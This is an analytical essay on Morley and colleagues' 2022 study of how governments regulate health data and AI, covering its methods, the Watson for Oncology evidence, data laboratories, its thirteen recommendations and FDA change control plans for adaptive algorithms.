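# Governing Health Data and AI Across Countries: The 2022 Study by Jessica Morley and Colleagues

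## Why the study was commissioned and the case for common rules

*Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care*, by Jessica Morley, Lisa Murphy, Abhishek Mishra and colleagues, is a study of how national governments control the use of health data and artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. It appeared in *JMIR Formative Research* on 31 January 2022. The authors found that developers were producing AI for health care faster than governments were writing rules for it, and that the officials they interviewed from ten governments wanted more consistency between countries. The study makes 13 policy recommendations in response.

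Morley and her colleagues call rules for health AI "governance mechanisms", meaning policies, ethical standards, methods of evaluation and regulation. When they wrote, none was internationally recognized. They spend most of their introduction arguing that this was a problem and that governments should solve it together.

### Who asked for the study and who wrote it

The research was commissioned by the Global Digital Health Partnership (GDHP), a group of governments that share their experience of putting digital health services into use. The partnership began with a summit in Canberra on 19 and 20 February 2018. According to AcademyHealth's *Why is the Global Digital Health Partnership important for populations globally?*, the summit brought together officials from thirteen countries, Hong Kong and the World Health Organization (WHO). The Australian Digital Health Agency ran the secretariat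 for the first 18 months. By the time of the study, the partnership's members were 30 countries and territories and the WHO.

The partnership works mainly through summits and white papers. *Global Partnership Leads the Way to Advance Digital Health*, from the US government's office for health information technology (ONC), lists five work streams, none of them on AI: data exchange between record systems, engagement with clinicians and consumers, cyber security, policy, and evaluation. The Australian Digital Health Agency's *International collaboration on digital health best practice supports global response to COVID-19* (2020) shows that none of the four white papers the partnership released in July 2020, under India's chairmanship, was about AI either.

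The GDHP turned to England for its work on AI. The NHS AI Lab was a specialist unit inside NHSX, the technology policy arm of England's National Health Service (NHS). NHSX's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a £250 million investment in the Lab. Kassandra Karpathakis, who headed the Lab's AI strategy, conceived and supervised the project and designed its methods with Lisa Murphy. Karpathakis and Murphy did the research and analysis with Jessica Morley of the Oxford Internet Institute and Abhishek Mishra, a doctoral researcher. Morley, Murphy and Karpathakis wrote the first draft. The fifth author, NHSX's Director of AI Indra Joshi, only reviewed and edited, according to the authorship statement.

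Morley and Mishra held Wellcome Trust doctoral scholarships. Morley also declared research funding from Google, Vodafone and the Digital Catapult, and stated that no funder had a part in the study. The employment of the other three authors probably deserves more attention, because Murphy, Karpathakis and Joshi all worked for NHSX at the time of writing. In *Ensuring the UK is a destination of choice for AI development*, Joshi (2020) described NHSX as positioning the UK to be the country where innovators choose to test AI products. The 2022 article holds up an NHSX database of chest scans as a model for others and names the GDHP among the bodies that could lead international work. Both judgements may be fair, but the first comes from staff of the database's operator and the second from researchers the GDHP commissioned.

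The journal article was the second publication from this research, after the Lab's policy report, "AI for healthcare: Creating an international approach together", usually called the white paper. According to Canada Health Infoway's (2021) notice for a webinar at which Karpathakis presented the findings, the white paper dates from December 2020. Morley and colleagues submitted the article in June 2021. The evidence is therefore more than a year older than the article's publication date suggests, and it describes governments as they stood in 2020. The article concentrates on the interviews and a focus group, and leaves the full list of recommendations to an appendix.

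### The seven stages of an AI product

Hospitals rarely use a bare algorithm. They use a product or service with AI somewhere inside it, such as a chatbot that asks about symptoms and suggests where to seek care. The authors call these AI-driven technologies, and they argue that rules should cover the whole of a product's life. NHS AI Lab's *Creating an international approach to AI for healthcare*, a summary of the white paper, divides that life into seven stages. Take a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays:

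1. Business and use case development: a health service establishes that patients wait too long for a radiologist, and that quicker reading would help them.
2. Design: the developers decide what the software will do, for instance move worrying scans to the top of the radiologist's queue.
3. Procurement of training and test data: they obtain thousands of old X-rays with the diagnoses attached, and set some aside.
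4. Building: they train the model on the rest.
5. Testing and validation: they run it on the X-rays they set aside and count the missed cases and false alarms.
6. Deployment: a hospital connects the software to its imaging system and teaches staff to use it.
7. Monitoring: the hospital checks that the software still works after, say, the purchase of a new scanner. If it does not, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

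A regulator who inspects only the finished software will learn how many cases of pneumonia it misses, but may not learn where the X-rays used to develop it came from or whether the patients had any say in their use.

### The arguments for coordination

That gap matters because the seven stages can take place in different countries. A firm could collect its X-rays in one country, build the model in a second and sell it in a third. Morley and colleagues point out that some international agreements cover data sharing, including for biobanks and medical image collections, but that most of the data behind AI falls outside them. Countries also differ in their data protection laws and in which uses of data their citizens find acceptable. A company can therefore choose the most permissive country for each task, which Morley and colleagues call ethics shopping or ethics dumping. They fear that companies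 will train products in countries with weak protections, typically poorer ones, for patients in richer and better protected countries.

They add that this happened in the past with medical and biomedical products, but they do not name an AI company that has done it. Their argument therefore shows that companies could abuse the differences between countries, but not how many have. It also supports common rules only if those rules are demanding. A shared standard set at the level of the country with the weakest rules would remove the incentive to shop around but leave patients no better protected. When Morley and colleagues discuss how countries might rely on each other's approvals, they warn against settling for the lowest common denominator.

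Morley and her colleagues also argue that designers' choices about what a product shows people and encourages them to do reflect the values of the designers' own society. They contrast the United Kingdom, where they see individual empowerment and autonomy as central, with China, where they see harmony and the collective good as more prominent. For example, a tool that tells users how their health compares with that of people in their social network might be acceptable in one country but offend people in another enough to damage their trust in medical AI generally.

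Countries A and B are hypothetical, and the example fits poorly with a case for common rules. If two societies reasonably disagree about such a tool, a single rule would have to override one society's view. The argument does support disclosure, so that a health service knows which assumptions it is importing. Morley and colleagues ask for something similar when they say countries should recognise differences in social values at the outset.

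The economic argument for common rules is that they would protect competition. When standards and regulations differ between countries, companies have to develop different products for different markets. Large firms can absorb the expense more easily than start-ups, so small firms struggle to compete and may sell themselves to larger ones. Health services then depend on a few dominant suppliers that they cannot easily leave. Morley and colleagues expect AI projects to fail for this reason, as they say earlier technology programmes did, and they cite a 2007 paper on the NHS's troubled National Programme for IT. The argument is plausible, but they don't estimate how much the differing rules cost. A strict common standard would also weigh more heavily on small firms, even if they had to meet it only once.

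Morley and her colleagues give two further reasons for treating health care as a special case. Badly designed tools can injure patients, so every country should want the same high standard. The COVID-19 pandemic also showed that the health of one population depends on the health of others. The second reason is much stronger for vaccines than for software, since a faulty X-ray model used in one country does not harm patients in another.

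### Watson for Oncology in China

The remaining argument is technical. An AI model that is accurate where its developers trained it may be less accurate elsewhere, because hospitals use different equipment and treat different patients. Without common requirements for testing, nobody may notice the problem before the product reaches the clinic. Morley and colleagues give the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that suggests cancer treatments. Citing two studies, they write that developers trained it on data from a US hospital and that its use in China led to inaccurate and potentially unsafe advice.

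One study, *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), compared Watson's recommendations with the treatments that specialists at a hospital in Changsha had chosen. A doctor enters a patient's details into Watson, which sorts possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". For the study, a physician who did not know the actual treatments entered the cases of 182 lung cancer patients whom the hospital had treated in late 2017. Watson could not handle 33 of them. In 98 of the other 149 cases (65.8%), the specialists' choice fell into one of Watson's top two categories, which the researchers counted as agreement.

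Watson agreed with the Chinese doctors in only two-thirds of the cancer cases, but two local practices accounted for 41 of the 51 disagreements. In 34 cases, the doctors had given chemotherapy and radiotherapy one after the other, while Watson recommended giving them together. The researchers explain that their patients often cannot tolerate the combination. In seven cases, the doctors had used icotinib or Endostar, which Chinese oncologists prescribe in place of the drugs on Watson's list. If Watson had offered these options, agreement would have reached 93.2%.

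The other cited study, *Concordance Study Between IBM Watson for Oncology and Clinical Practice for Patients* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), covered 362 patients with seven kinds of cancer. Agreement between Watson and clinical practice varied by cancer and was significantly lower only for gastric cancer. The researchers suspected that this was due to differences in the drugs available and in how common each cancer is. They concluded that Watson needed to adapt to China faster.

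*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) includes both studies and reports an overall agreement of 81.52% across 1,807 patients in China, South Korea and India. Its breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 84%, so the overall figure should be read only as a little over four in five. Agreement varied widely between individual studies, from 23.2% to 95.83% across the 26 evaluations of Watson found by a 2026 systematic review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*.

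Most of this evidence does not show that Watson gave unsafe advice. An agreement rate measures how often Watson and the local doctors chose the same treatment, and when they differed, either could have been right. The Hospitalist reported that researchers who compared Watson with ten Chinese oncologists on breast cancer made the same point, though some of the researchers had ties to IBM. Watson's advice did not determine anyone's care in the Changsha study, since the hospital had already treated the patients. Liu and colleagues do describe one dangerous recommendation among 149 patients. A patient with stage III lung cancer also had active tuberculosis, which Watson did not take into account. The standard chemoradiotherapy it recommended could have spread the tuberculosis and killed the patient quickly, so the doctors treated the infection first.

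Morley and colleagues do not discuss the evidence on survival, which, if anything, favours Watson. In *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020), researchers in Qingdao followed 235 gastric cancer patients. The doctors' treatment matched one of Watson's options in 54.5% of cases, and those patients survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the rest. After adjustment for cancer stage and tumour type, their risk of death at any given time was 0.37 times that of the others. (The abstract gives 0.31, the unadjusted figure.) Mao, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer*, found 66.9% agreement among 175 patients, and again longer survival where the treatments matched. Neither study assigned patients to treatments at random, and people who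 are fit enough for the standard treatment and can afford it would probably live longer anyway. The results therefore do not prove that Watson's recommendations were better than the doctors', but they are hard to reconcile with a system that routinely gave dangerous advice.

Watson is also an odd example of a model that loses accuracy on new patients. It drew heavily on US treatment guidelines and on the expertise of doctors at one American hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, and much of the disagreement arose because Chinese guidelines, drug approvals and insurance differ. Mutations in the EGFR gene, which affect the choice of lung cancer drug, would fit the argument better because they reflect a biological difference: they occur in about 15% of Western patients and in half or more of Chinese ones. Liu and colleagues found no effect of these mutations on agreement, but they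 had confirmed the mutation in only eight patients and did not know the status of 97, so their study could hardly have detected an effect.

A narrower claim still holds, which is that a health service should test an imported system on its own patients and against its own treatment guidelines before relying on it. Common rules could require such a test, and Morley and colleagues do want countries to standardise requirements for local adaptation, among other things. Identical rules about treatment would not have helped, because the Chinese doctors often had good reasons to depart from American practice.

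### What the authors concede

Morley and colleagues accept that some variation between countries is justified. Governments invest in health AI partly because they want to lead the field, and they disagree about which rules will help them do so. According to the study, US policy makers wanted as little regulation as possible because they thought it stifles innovation, while British policy makers thought that proportionate regulation helps innovators by giving them clarity and keeps the public's trust. Some differences in rules come from disagreements like this one or from different social values. Others exist only because the technology moved quickly and officials had no time to consult each other. Coordination could more easily reduce these accidental differences, but Morley and colleagues do not estimate how much of the variation they account for.

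Adaptive algorithms continue to learn and change after they reach the market. Morley and colleagues concede that, even if every government were willing to adopt the same mechanisms, there was no explicit agreement on which ones would keep such systems safe. They conclude that any international policy would need regular review and more flexibility than earlier international agreements had, and that governments would have to be open with one another about rules they were still developing.

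## What documents and interviews with ten governments showed

Before recommending common rules, Morley and colleagues needed to know which rules governments already had, so they read academic papers and policy documents, then interviewed officials from ten governments. The interviews are the better evidence, because officials admitted to problems that governments would probably leave out of a published strategy. But ten interviews cannot represent the whole partnership, and all ten governments were wealthy.

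### A week of reading

The desk review took about a week, with two days for searching and three for reading, and two researchers worked on each part. For the academic part, the researchers searched Scopus, PubMed and Google Scholar for papers on AI and policy or AI and regulation. They kept papers in English from 2015 to 2020 that dealt with the governance of health data and AI in a GDHP country, and left out papers about a single algorithm. They read 260 abstracts and chose 32 papers.

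This was a scoping review, which maps what people have written on a subject and usually does not grade the quality of each paper. Morley and colleagues acknowledge that the review could include papers regardless of quality, and that weak ones may have skewed the topics they later raised with officials. They also accept that reading the literature quickly left gaps in their knowledge when they designed and analysed the interviews.

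The policy documents came from Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers searched Google for phrases such as a country's name followed by "health AI policy", and looked through the websites of health ministries, digital health agencies and medical device regulators. The English search phrases probably missed much of what Japan and South Korea publish in their own languages.

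The choice of these eight countries is hard to follow. According to the article, they had confirmed that they would give an interview, and the GDHP had nominated them as some of its more active members. Yet the United States, Japan and India are not among the ten governments interviewed. They may have dropped out, but the article does not explain their absence. Only Australia, Canada, South Korea and Singapore appear in both lists, plus the United Kingdom if Wales counts. The researchers had no comparable set of documents to check what officials from the other five governments told them. The article's account of US and Japanese plans for adaptive algorithms is based only on written sources.

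### Who spoke for the ten governments

The researchers approached 16 members of the partnership, and ten were available: Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Italy, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Uruguay and Wales. This was a convenience sample, based on availability, but the researchers also wanted a geographical spread and drew on an earlier NHSX survey of the partnership's members. That survey is difficult to trace because Morley and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the AHSN Network, a group of English health innovation bodies, and the report's title describes a "state of the nation" survey.

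Two researchers conducted each interview, with translation for Uruguay and South Korea, and a contractor transcribed the recordings. The team had already drawn six codes from the papers and documents. Codes are labels attached to passages of text so that researchers can compare passages on the same subject. Two researchers coded each transcript separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The whole team then condensed the codes into four broader themes: leadership and oversight, the "ecosystem" around AI products, standards and regulation, and engagement with the public and other stakeholders. Double coding protects against one person's misreading, but not against assumptions the whole team shared. The article does not report how often the two coders disagreed.

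Morley and colleagues call their coding of the interviews inductive, which normally means that researchers develop the labels, or codes, from the transcripts. They did work that way with the papers and documents, but they started coding the interviews with the six codes they already had, so they could more easily overlook a remark that fitted none of them. The similarity between the subjects raised in the interviews and in the literature is therefore less impressive than it looks. Still, the interviewees did not simply follow the researchers' lead. The team expected the pandemic to have changed AI and data policy and planned the interviews accordingly, but officials brought it up fairly rarely.

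The interviewees were senior policy makers describing their own governments to a research team led from another government's health service, so they had some reason to make their programmes look well run. That makes their admissions of difficulty, which make up most of the findings, more believable than their reports of progress.

A more serious problem is that no low-income country took part. The World Bank classes all ten places as high-income, and India, a poorer country, appears only in the document search and the later focus group. Morley and colleagues warn of ethics dumping in their introduction, but they interviewed no officials from the countries most exposed to it, so the interviews contain no direct evidence on whether it was happening. They concede that their sample gave them a relatively narrow range of opinions and may have biased the findings, and they describe the study as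 a starting point for further research.

### Oversight

All ten governments reported having an organisation responsible for digital health. Between them, these organisations supported research, oversaw purchasing, set strategy, regulated products and put technology into use, and some did several of these jobs. Some could only advise, while others could influence legislation and standards. Morley and colleagues link the variation to each country's progress with AI. Officials in countries at an early stage saw less need for strict oversight.

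This matters for any international agreement because a government has to assign it to a body that can carry it out. An advisory body could send a common standard to hospitals but could not make a company meet it.

Officials agreed that a government should set a national vision for health AI, based on where AI could most improve health, and let regions adapt it. Few people would object to that, and it settles little. A more informative finding was that many participants complained that their countries made separate policies on data, AI and simpler digital products such as apps, and that these policies did not fit together. The developer of a symptom-checking app that uses AI could be subject to all three.

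Readers usually cannot tell how many governments held each view, because Morley and colleagues seldom give numbers or name a country. They mostly refer to "participants", which covers both the interviewees and the six members of the focus group.

### Health data and the Hong Kong laboratory

Before anyone can train a medical model on patients' records, a country needs laws that allow organisations to share and link the records, a secure place to store them, and an agreed procedure for analysing them. The officials broadly understood this, but some countries had built much more of this than others. Morley and colleagues single out Hong Kong's Data Collaboration Laboratory as an excellent example. The Hospital Authority, which runs Hong Kong's public hospitals, began building electronic records in the 1990s. These records now cover much of the population and span decades for many patients.

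*Health Data Collaboration Projects 2024*, a notice from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, sets out how a research team gets access to health data. The lead researcher, who must come from one of Hong Kong's publicly funded universities, submits a proposal with ethics approval and the university's written support. A steering group at the laboratory considers whether the project is for the public good and whether the necessary data and tools are ready. If the group accepts the proposal, the university signs a collaboration agreement and the researchers sign undertakings. Laboratory staff then prepare a set of records for the project, without patients' identities, and the team can begin. A member of the Hospital Authority's staff collaborates on the project.

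At the time of the study, researchers had to do this work on the laboratory's computers, at its premises. They could take away results but not patients' records. The laboratory also offers a sample of about 200,000 patients on which researchers can try out ideas. Researchers who use the sample have a month after their last visit to request copies of summary figures and program scripts, according to the Hospital Authority's *Self-service Data Platform*. The agreements for full projects give the laboratory the right to use any model that proves clinically useful, so that hospitals do not have to negotiate for it afterwards.

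One such model looks for hip fractures on X-rays. It was under consideration for wider use when Morley and colleagues wrote, and the Hospital Authority's *Data collaboration for research and development* reports that all the Authority's hospitals now have it. Lui Chun-tat, an emergency consultant at the Authority, says it detects fractures with 96% accuracy. *Automatic Hip Fracture Detection and Application in HA* (2025), a conference abstract, puts misdiagnosis without such help at up to 10%. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a single accuracy rate does not separate missed fractures from false alarms. Neither source reports whether patients have done better since the software was introduced.

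The laboratory has supported about 400 researchers and more than 60 projects, 34 of which have led to publications. The hip model is the only one the Hospital Authority names as in use. The Authority was still working with universities to bring others into clinics, including models that predict the risk of liver cancer and heart disease. Good data and a right to use the results evidently help, but most projects still don't get past the research stage.

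Access has also widened since the study. The University of Hong Kong opened a remote site on its medical campus in July 2022, according to HKU's *Facilities and Services*, and technology companies in Hong Kong's Science Park have been able to use the 200,000-patient sample since March 2024. A company spun off from the Hospital Authority now provides the data services, one of which, according to HKU, offers access to more than 30 years of records for a fee. The usage rules in HKU (2026) remain strict. Researchers may not bring in phones or cameras, remove data without written permission, or try to match the records with information they hold about a patient.

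These controls would make ethics dumping difficult, because the Authority knows who is using the records and for what. They help less with international cooperation, because universities and companies in Hong Kong can get access to the records, but a start-up in Uruguay would apparently need a local partner.

### England's chest scan database

Officials were frustrated that AI models so often stayed in the laboratory. They blamed a lack of money, a lack of skills, and unclear procedures and regulations. Many wanted more technical staff inside their health services, but for now they relied on private companies to turn research into products. They had few suggestions for removing these barriers beyond matching what developers build more closely to what health services need.

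Morley and colleagues offer the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database as an example of how to do that. NHSX, where three of the five authors worked, set it up in 2020. Its organisers asked hospitals across the United Kingdom for scans and clinical details of every patient who tested positive for COVID-19, and of a random sample of those who tested negative, as *A pipeline to further enhance quality, integrity and reusability of the NCCID* explains. Developers could train models on one part of the collection for free. NHSX kept another part to test the models, and planned to put the best ones into hospitals. In return, developers had to let the NHS use their models for free during the pandemic. *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database* says such models might, for example, distinguish COVID-19 from other respiratory illnesses or estimate a patient's risk of death.

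Researchers did use the database to train several models for *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. By then, it held 45,635 X-rays from 19,700 patients at 26 hospital centres. The researchers excluded every case from the Leeds area from the training data so that they could test the models on X-rays from Leeds.

There is much less evidence that the database solved the problem officials had complained about, which was getting AI into hospitals. Morley and colleagues call it an effective connection between supply and demand, but they describe what it "should" achieve and do not name a model that reached patients through it. *Learning From International Comparators of National Medical Imaging Initiatives for AI Development* is more reserved, reporting that the database showed both the merits and the challenges of collecting scans centrally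 and led to a proposal for a general national imaging platform.

The NHS AI Lab had similar trouble in its wider work. *A mixed methods formative evaluation of the United Kingdom National Health Service* draws on 1,021 documents and 85 interviews. It finds that the Lab made important contributions to policy and regulation, and that some of the technologies gave a high return on investment. But changing objectives, limited capacity and a poor fit with the service's needs held back the technologies' introduction and spread. Other governments could therefore learn from England's experience of the problem, though England hardly had a proven solution to offer them.

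### Regulation

Every government interviewed had run into complex problems when it tried to regulate health AI, according to the NHS AI Lab. Officials did not agree on how much AI regulation should cover, partly because rules about data overlap with rules about medical products. It was also unclear who was responsible at each stage of a product's life. For example, a hospital might buy a new scanner, and the software it uses to detect pneumonia might then begin to miss cases. The developer, the hospital and the device regulator could each think one of the others was responsible for checking the software. Regulators also lacked staff with the skills to assess AI.

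The participants did agree that governments should add new regulations only where AI has features that existing medical device rules cannot handle. This is a sensible default, but it does not settle the original disagreement, because governments still have to decide which features those are.

Participants' concerns about testing matched three weaknesses that Larson and colleagues had identified in European device law. Regulators had no way to compare similar algorithms directly, they asked for too little detail about safety and performance, and nobody had the resources to check a product at each hospital that installed it. Participants wanted developers to publish their results and code, and to show that a product improved on current practice in its benefits and costs.

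They also wanted more flexible ways than randomised trials to prove that a product works. Trials are slow, and an algorithm may have changed before one ends. But the request deserves some caution, because without trials a health service may be left with evidence as ambiguous as the survival studies of Watson for Oncology.

### Wary clinicians and missing patients

Half of the countries reported that their clinicians were apprehensive about AI. Clinicians worried about the quality and privacy of data, did not understand the technology well, feared that it would replace them, or expected it to disrupt their routines and create more work. These are officials' impressions, since the researchers did not interview clinicians as a group. The reasons call for different responses, because training may help a doctor who does not understand AI but will do little for one who correctly expects a badly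 designed product to create more work.

Officials strongly favoured having regulators publish the evidence and reasoning behind approval decisions, so that patients, clinicians and companies could see why one product had passed and another had not. Governments had tried to involve the public in making the rules through formal consultations, research with particular groups and direct feedback on products, but several said they had struggled. Canada, which treats public engagement as a priority, reported that only a small part of the population could contribute meaningfully, so officials mostly heard from "the loudest voices" and from people who regularly took part.

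Other governments were indifferent to public engagement or gave it low priority. Morley and colleagues suggest that this may reflect cultural differences. It may equally reflect some countries being at an early stage, or officials' doubts about whether consultation works, and the interviews do not show which explanation is right. The NHS AI Lab recommends citizens' juries, where a group discusses a specific case in a supportive setting, and notes that the UK has used them on health data. A jury whose organisers select its members could reduce the problem that Canada described, but it would not help where a government has no interest in the public's views.

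### Whether health AI acts on its own

The study also found widespread confusion about what AI is. Morley and colleagues list several misconceptions, including that AI is useful only for medical images and that it is autonomous. In their view, health AI exists to support human decisions. This is inconsistent with their introduction, which refers to emerging technologies that "act autonomously". One of their examples of an AI product, the chatbot that assesses symptoms, also advises patients without a clinician.

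The correction was probably accurate for most products in 2020, but it no longer holds as a general rule. In October 2026, Utah approved a system from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic allowed AI to renew prescriptions but not to issue new ones (Utah Department of Commerce, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*).

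*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes how the new pilot removes the doctor from the decision in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions before any human has seen them, and a physician reviews them daily. In the third, the system still issues prescriptions without prior review, but physicians review only a weekly sample.

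Utah has kept the risks small. The system treats only adults, does not handle severe acne, and offers topical treatments but no pills. It uses face photographs and structured clinical data to choose among pre-approved treatments, and the pilot ends after a year. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. As with Watson, agreement doesn't show that patients had good results, though the stakes are much lower for acne than for cancer.

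The officials' uncertainty about what regulation covers and who is responsible for it persists, even within one country. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can suspend its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. She asked whether the system counts as a medical device, whether it needed permission from the US Food and Drug Administration before the pilot began, and whether federal law allows software to prescribe.

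## The focus group and the thirteen recommendations

Before settling on their recommendations, Morley and colleagues took the four themes from the interviews to a focus group. They invited ten people with expertise in international health and technology organisations, including some from GDHP members that had been unable to give an interview. Six attended, and the GDHP members represented were Estonia, India and Canada. Canada had already given an interview, so the focus group added only two governments to the original ten.

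The preprint abstract of *Governing Data and AI for Healthcare* (Morley, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of participants as ten, while the published abstract gives six. The earlier figure is probably the number of people invited.

### How the researchers arrived at the list

The researchers split the participants into two online groups, with two researchers leading each. For each theme, they showed a statement and the reasoning behind it, then asked questions. Participants answered aloud or put notes on a shared whiteboard, and the researchers wrote notes for those who did not write their own. If a researcher suggested that one problem caused another, participants could object immediately.

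*Governing Data and Artificial Intelligence for Health Care* describes the focus group as more "idea-testing than idea-generating". A small group can be useful for testing ideas, for instance by catching a misreading of the interviews. But these participants heard the researchers' reasoning before they gave their own views, which made them more likely to agree. The four themes did not change after the session, and the paper does not mention any statement that the group rejected.

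Afterwards the whole research team met, summarized the points from both groups under each theme, and drew the recommendations from those summaries. Readers therefore can't trace a recommendation to its source, which might be eight interviews, one remark in the focus group or a policy document. Morley and colleagues also do not report which proposals they dropped or who disagreed. In their overview of the methods, they say the focus group discussed "proposed policy recommendations", but in their detailed account the team extracted the recommendations later. Participants may have seen drafts, but it is unclear whether they supported the final 13.

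### What the recommendations ask for

The table follows the wording in the NHS AI Lab's summary of the white paper. The Lab explains the problems behind each heading as a whole, so some pairings in the last column are inferences.

| Heading | Recommendation | What a government would do | Problem it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and oversight | 1. Define the need | Base its AI strategy on the health problems where AI could help most | Developers often do not know where the need is greatest |
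| | 2. End-to-end oversight | Oversee all seven stages of the AI life cycle, plus research, funding and workforce | Separate policies on data, AI and apps do not fit together |
| | 3. Provide regulatory clarity | Make its rules clear to developers, and clarify how they relate to other countries' rules | Officials disagree about how much AI regulation should cover |
| Ecosystem | 4. Align innovation with need | Fund research according to what patients and the health system need | Research and demand are poorly matched |
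| | 5. Access to quality data | Link health and social care records and let accredited researchers analyse them securely | Some countries have far better data systems than others |
| | 6. Deployment pipeline | Support products on their way from research into clinics | Models stay in the laboratory |
| | 7. Work across sectors | Explore partnerships with companies while protecting patients' interests | Health services lack money and technical skills |
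| Standards and regulation | 8. Clear and comprehensive standards | Set minimum evidence for every stage, with help from relevant disciplines and industries | Regulators ask for too little detail on safety and performance |
| | 9. International benchmarking standards | Agree common standards with other governments, and adapt them locally | Nobody can directly compare similar algorithms |
| | 10. Regulation throughout the life cycle | Define what regulation covers and who is responsible at each stage | Responsibility is unclear |
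| Engagement | 11. Design with users | Involve patients and staff in product design from the start | Clinicians expect disrupted routines and extra work |
| | 12. Demonstrable benefit | Win trust by introducing products that meet a real need | Public debate about AI stays theoretical |
| | 13. Invest in education | Teach the public, professionals and industry what AI is and where it helps | Many people misunderstand AI |

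Several of the thirteen recommendations overlap. Under recommendations 1, 4 and 12, governments should use AI where there is a need for it. Under 2, 8 and 10, they should cover the whole life cycle, though by different means.

The recommendations omit or barely mention some of what participants wanted. Participants strongly favoured involving the public in making the rules, but recommendation 11 involves patients only in designing products, and under recommendation 8 governments would write standards with "relevant disciplines and industries". Recommendation 2 includes workforce development as a supporting activity, but none of the 13 deals directly with regulators' shortage of staff who can assess AI.

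### Mostly work for single governments

A government could carry out 11 of the 13 recommendations alone. The recommendation on benchmarking standards requires several governments to work together, and the one on regulatory clarity partly does. This is odd for a study that begins with the argument that governments should solve the problem together. None of the recommendations covers data that a company collected abroad, although ethics dumping was one of the main reasons for wanting common rules. A government could use its national standards to require developers to disclose where their training data came from, but the list does not include this.

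The national focus is defensible, because a regulator can hardly rely on another country's approval before it has decided what its own approval covers. Morley and colleagues also argue that better national oversight would help countries warn each other about unsafe products. But if 30 governments each write their own minimum requirements for evidence, a start-up may have to meet all 30 sets.

The article contains more proposals for joint action than the list does. It suggests standard terms for sharing patients' data with companies, and international accreditation for secure research environments so that researchers could more easily work with another country's records. GDHP members also wanted an internationally developed AI syllabus for clinicians, taught during their medical training rather than in later courses. In the list, this appears only as a general call for countries to invest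 in education.

The biggest omission from the 13 recommendations is an international body to work with national representatives, build up countries' capabilities and ensure that they implement the recommended policies. Interviewees and focus group participants agreed that one was needed, but none of the recommendations would create it or give the job to an existing organisation. Morley and colleagues name three possible leaders: a focus group on health AI that the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union set up in 2018, which was already developing a way to benchmark models; the Global Partnership on AI, founded in 2020; and the GDHP itself. Morley and colleagues do not choose between the three or explain how any of them could make a reluctant government act.

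### No priorities, costs or measures of success

The list of 13 recommendations does not rank them, estimate their costs, assign them to particular bodies or set measures of success, so a health minister who accepted them all would not know where to start. Recommendation 6, for example, is for a "robust deployment pipeline", but without a target, such as the number of products in routine use after five years, almost any government could claim to have such a pipeline.

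The NHS AI Lab says it kept the recommendations general so that countries at any level of digital maturity could use them. That is a good reason not to prescribe a data laboratory like Hong Kong's to a country whose hospitals still use paper records, but a weaker one for leaving out priorities. Countries at different stages need different first steps, and the Lab could have suggested some for each stage.

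### How a regulator can approve changes in advance

Recommendation 10 is easier to judge, because the article describes a mechanism that could put part of it into practice. Medical device rules are mostly written for finished products. They suit a locked algorithm, which stays the same until its developer replaces it, but not an adaptive one. If every significant change needs a new application, the developer must either apply repeatedly or leave an outdated model in use.

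A predetermined change control plan lets the regulator approve certain changes before the developer makes them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress authorised such plans in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Morley and colleagues noted that Japan was considering a similar approach and urged other countries to evaluate it and test it on a larger scale.

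FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain. Suppose a company sells software that finds 90% of pneumonia cases on chest X-rays and wrongly flags 15% of patients without pneumonia. The company wants to retrain the model every January on the previous year's X-rays.

1. The company describes the changes it intends to make. It lists the yearly retraining, which should raise the detection rate to at least 93%, and compatibility with new makes of X-ray machine. It also states that its engineers will install the updates and that every hospital will get the same version.
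2. It writes a protocol for making and testing the changes. This covers where the new X-rays will come from, how two radiologists will confirm each diagnosis, and which X-rays the company will keep aside for testing. An update must reach the 93% target and may wrongly flag at most 16% of patients without pneumonia. The protocol also covers how the company will inform hospitals and when it will return to an older version.
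3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. For example, if most of the new X-rays come from large city hospitals, retraining could make the software less accurate elsewhere.
4. FDA reviews the plan along with the software. If it finds problems that the company cannot resolve, it may approve the software without the plan.
5. Each January, the company retrains and tests the model. If the new version meets every requirement, the company releases it, updates the instructions and documents the change. If not, hospitals keep the old version.

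The limit on false alarms is measured against the original software because, if each version only had to stay within one percentage point of the previous one, five updates could add five points without breaking the rule. The FDA's example of an intensive care alarm also compares the updated model with the original device.

The test set also has to be large enough. With 500 pneumonia cases, a measured detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points, almost as large as the improvement the company has promised. With 2,000 cases, the margin falls to about 1.3 points.

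### Which changes need a new application

| Change to the X-ray software | New application? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining raises detection to 94%, and false alarms stay at 15% | No | The plan includes retraining, and the model meets both requirements |
| The software works equally well with a new make of X-ray machine | No | The plan includes new machines and a test for them |
| Retraining raises detection to 95%, but false alarms rise to 20% | Probably, if the company wants to release it | The model fails one requirement |
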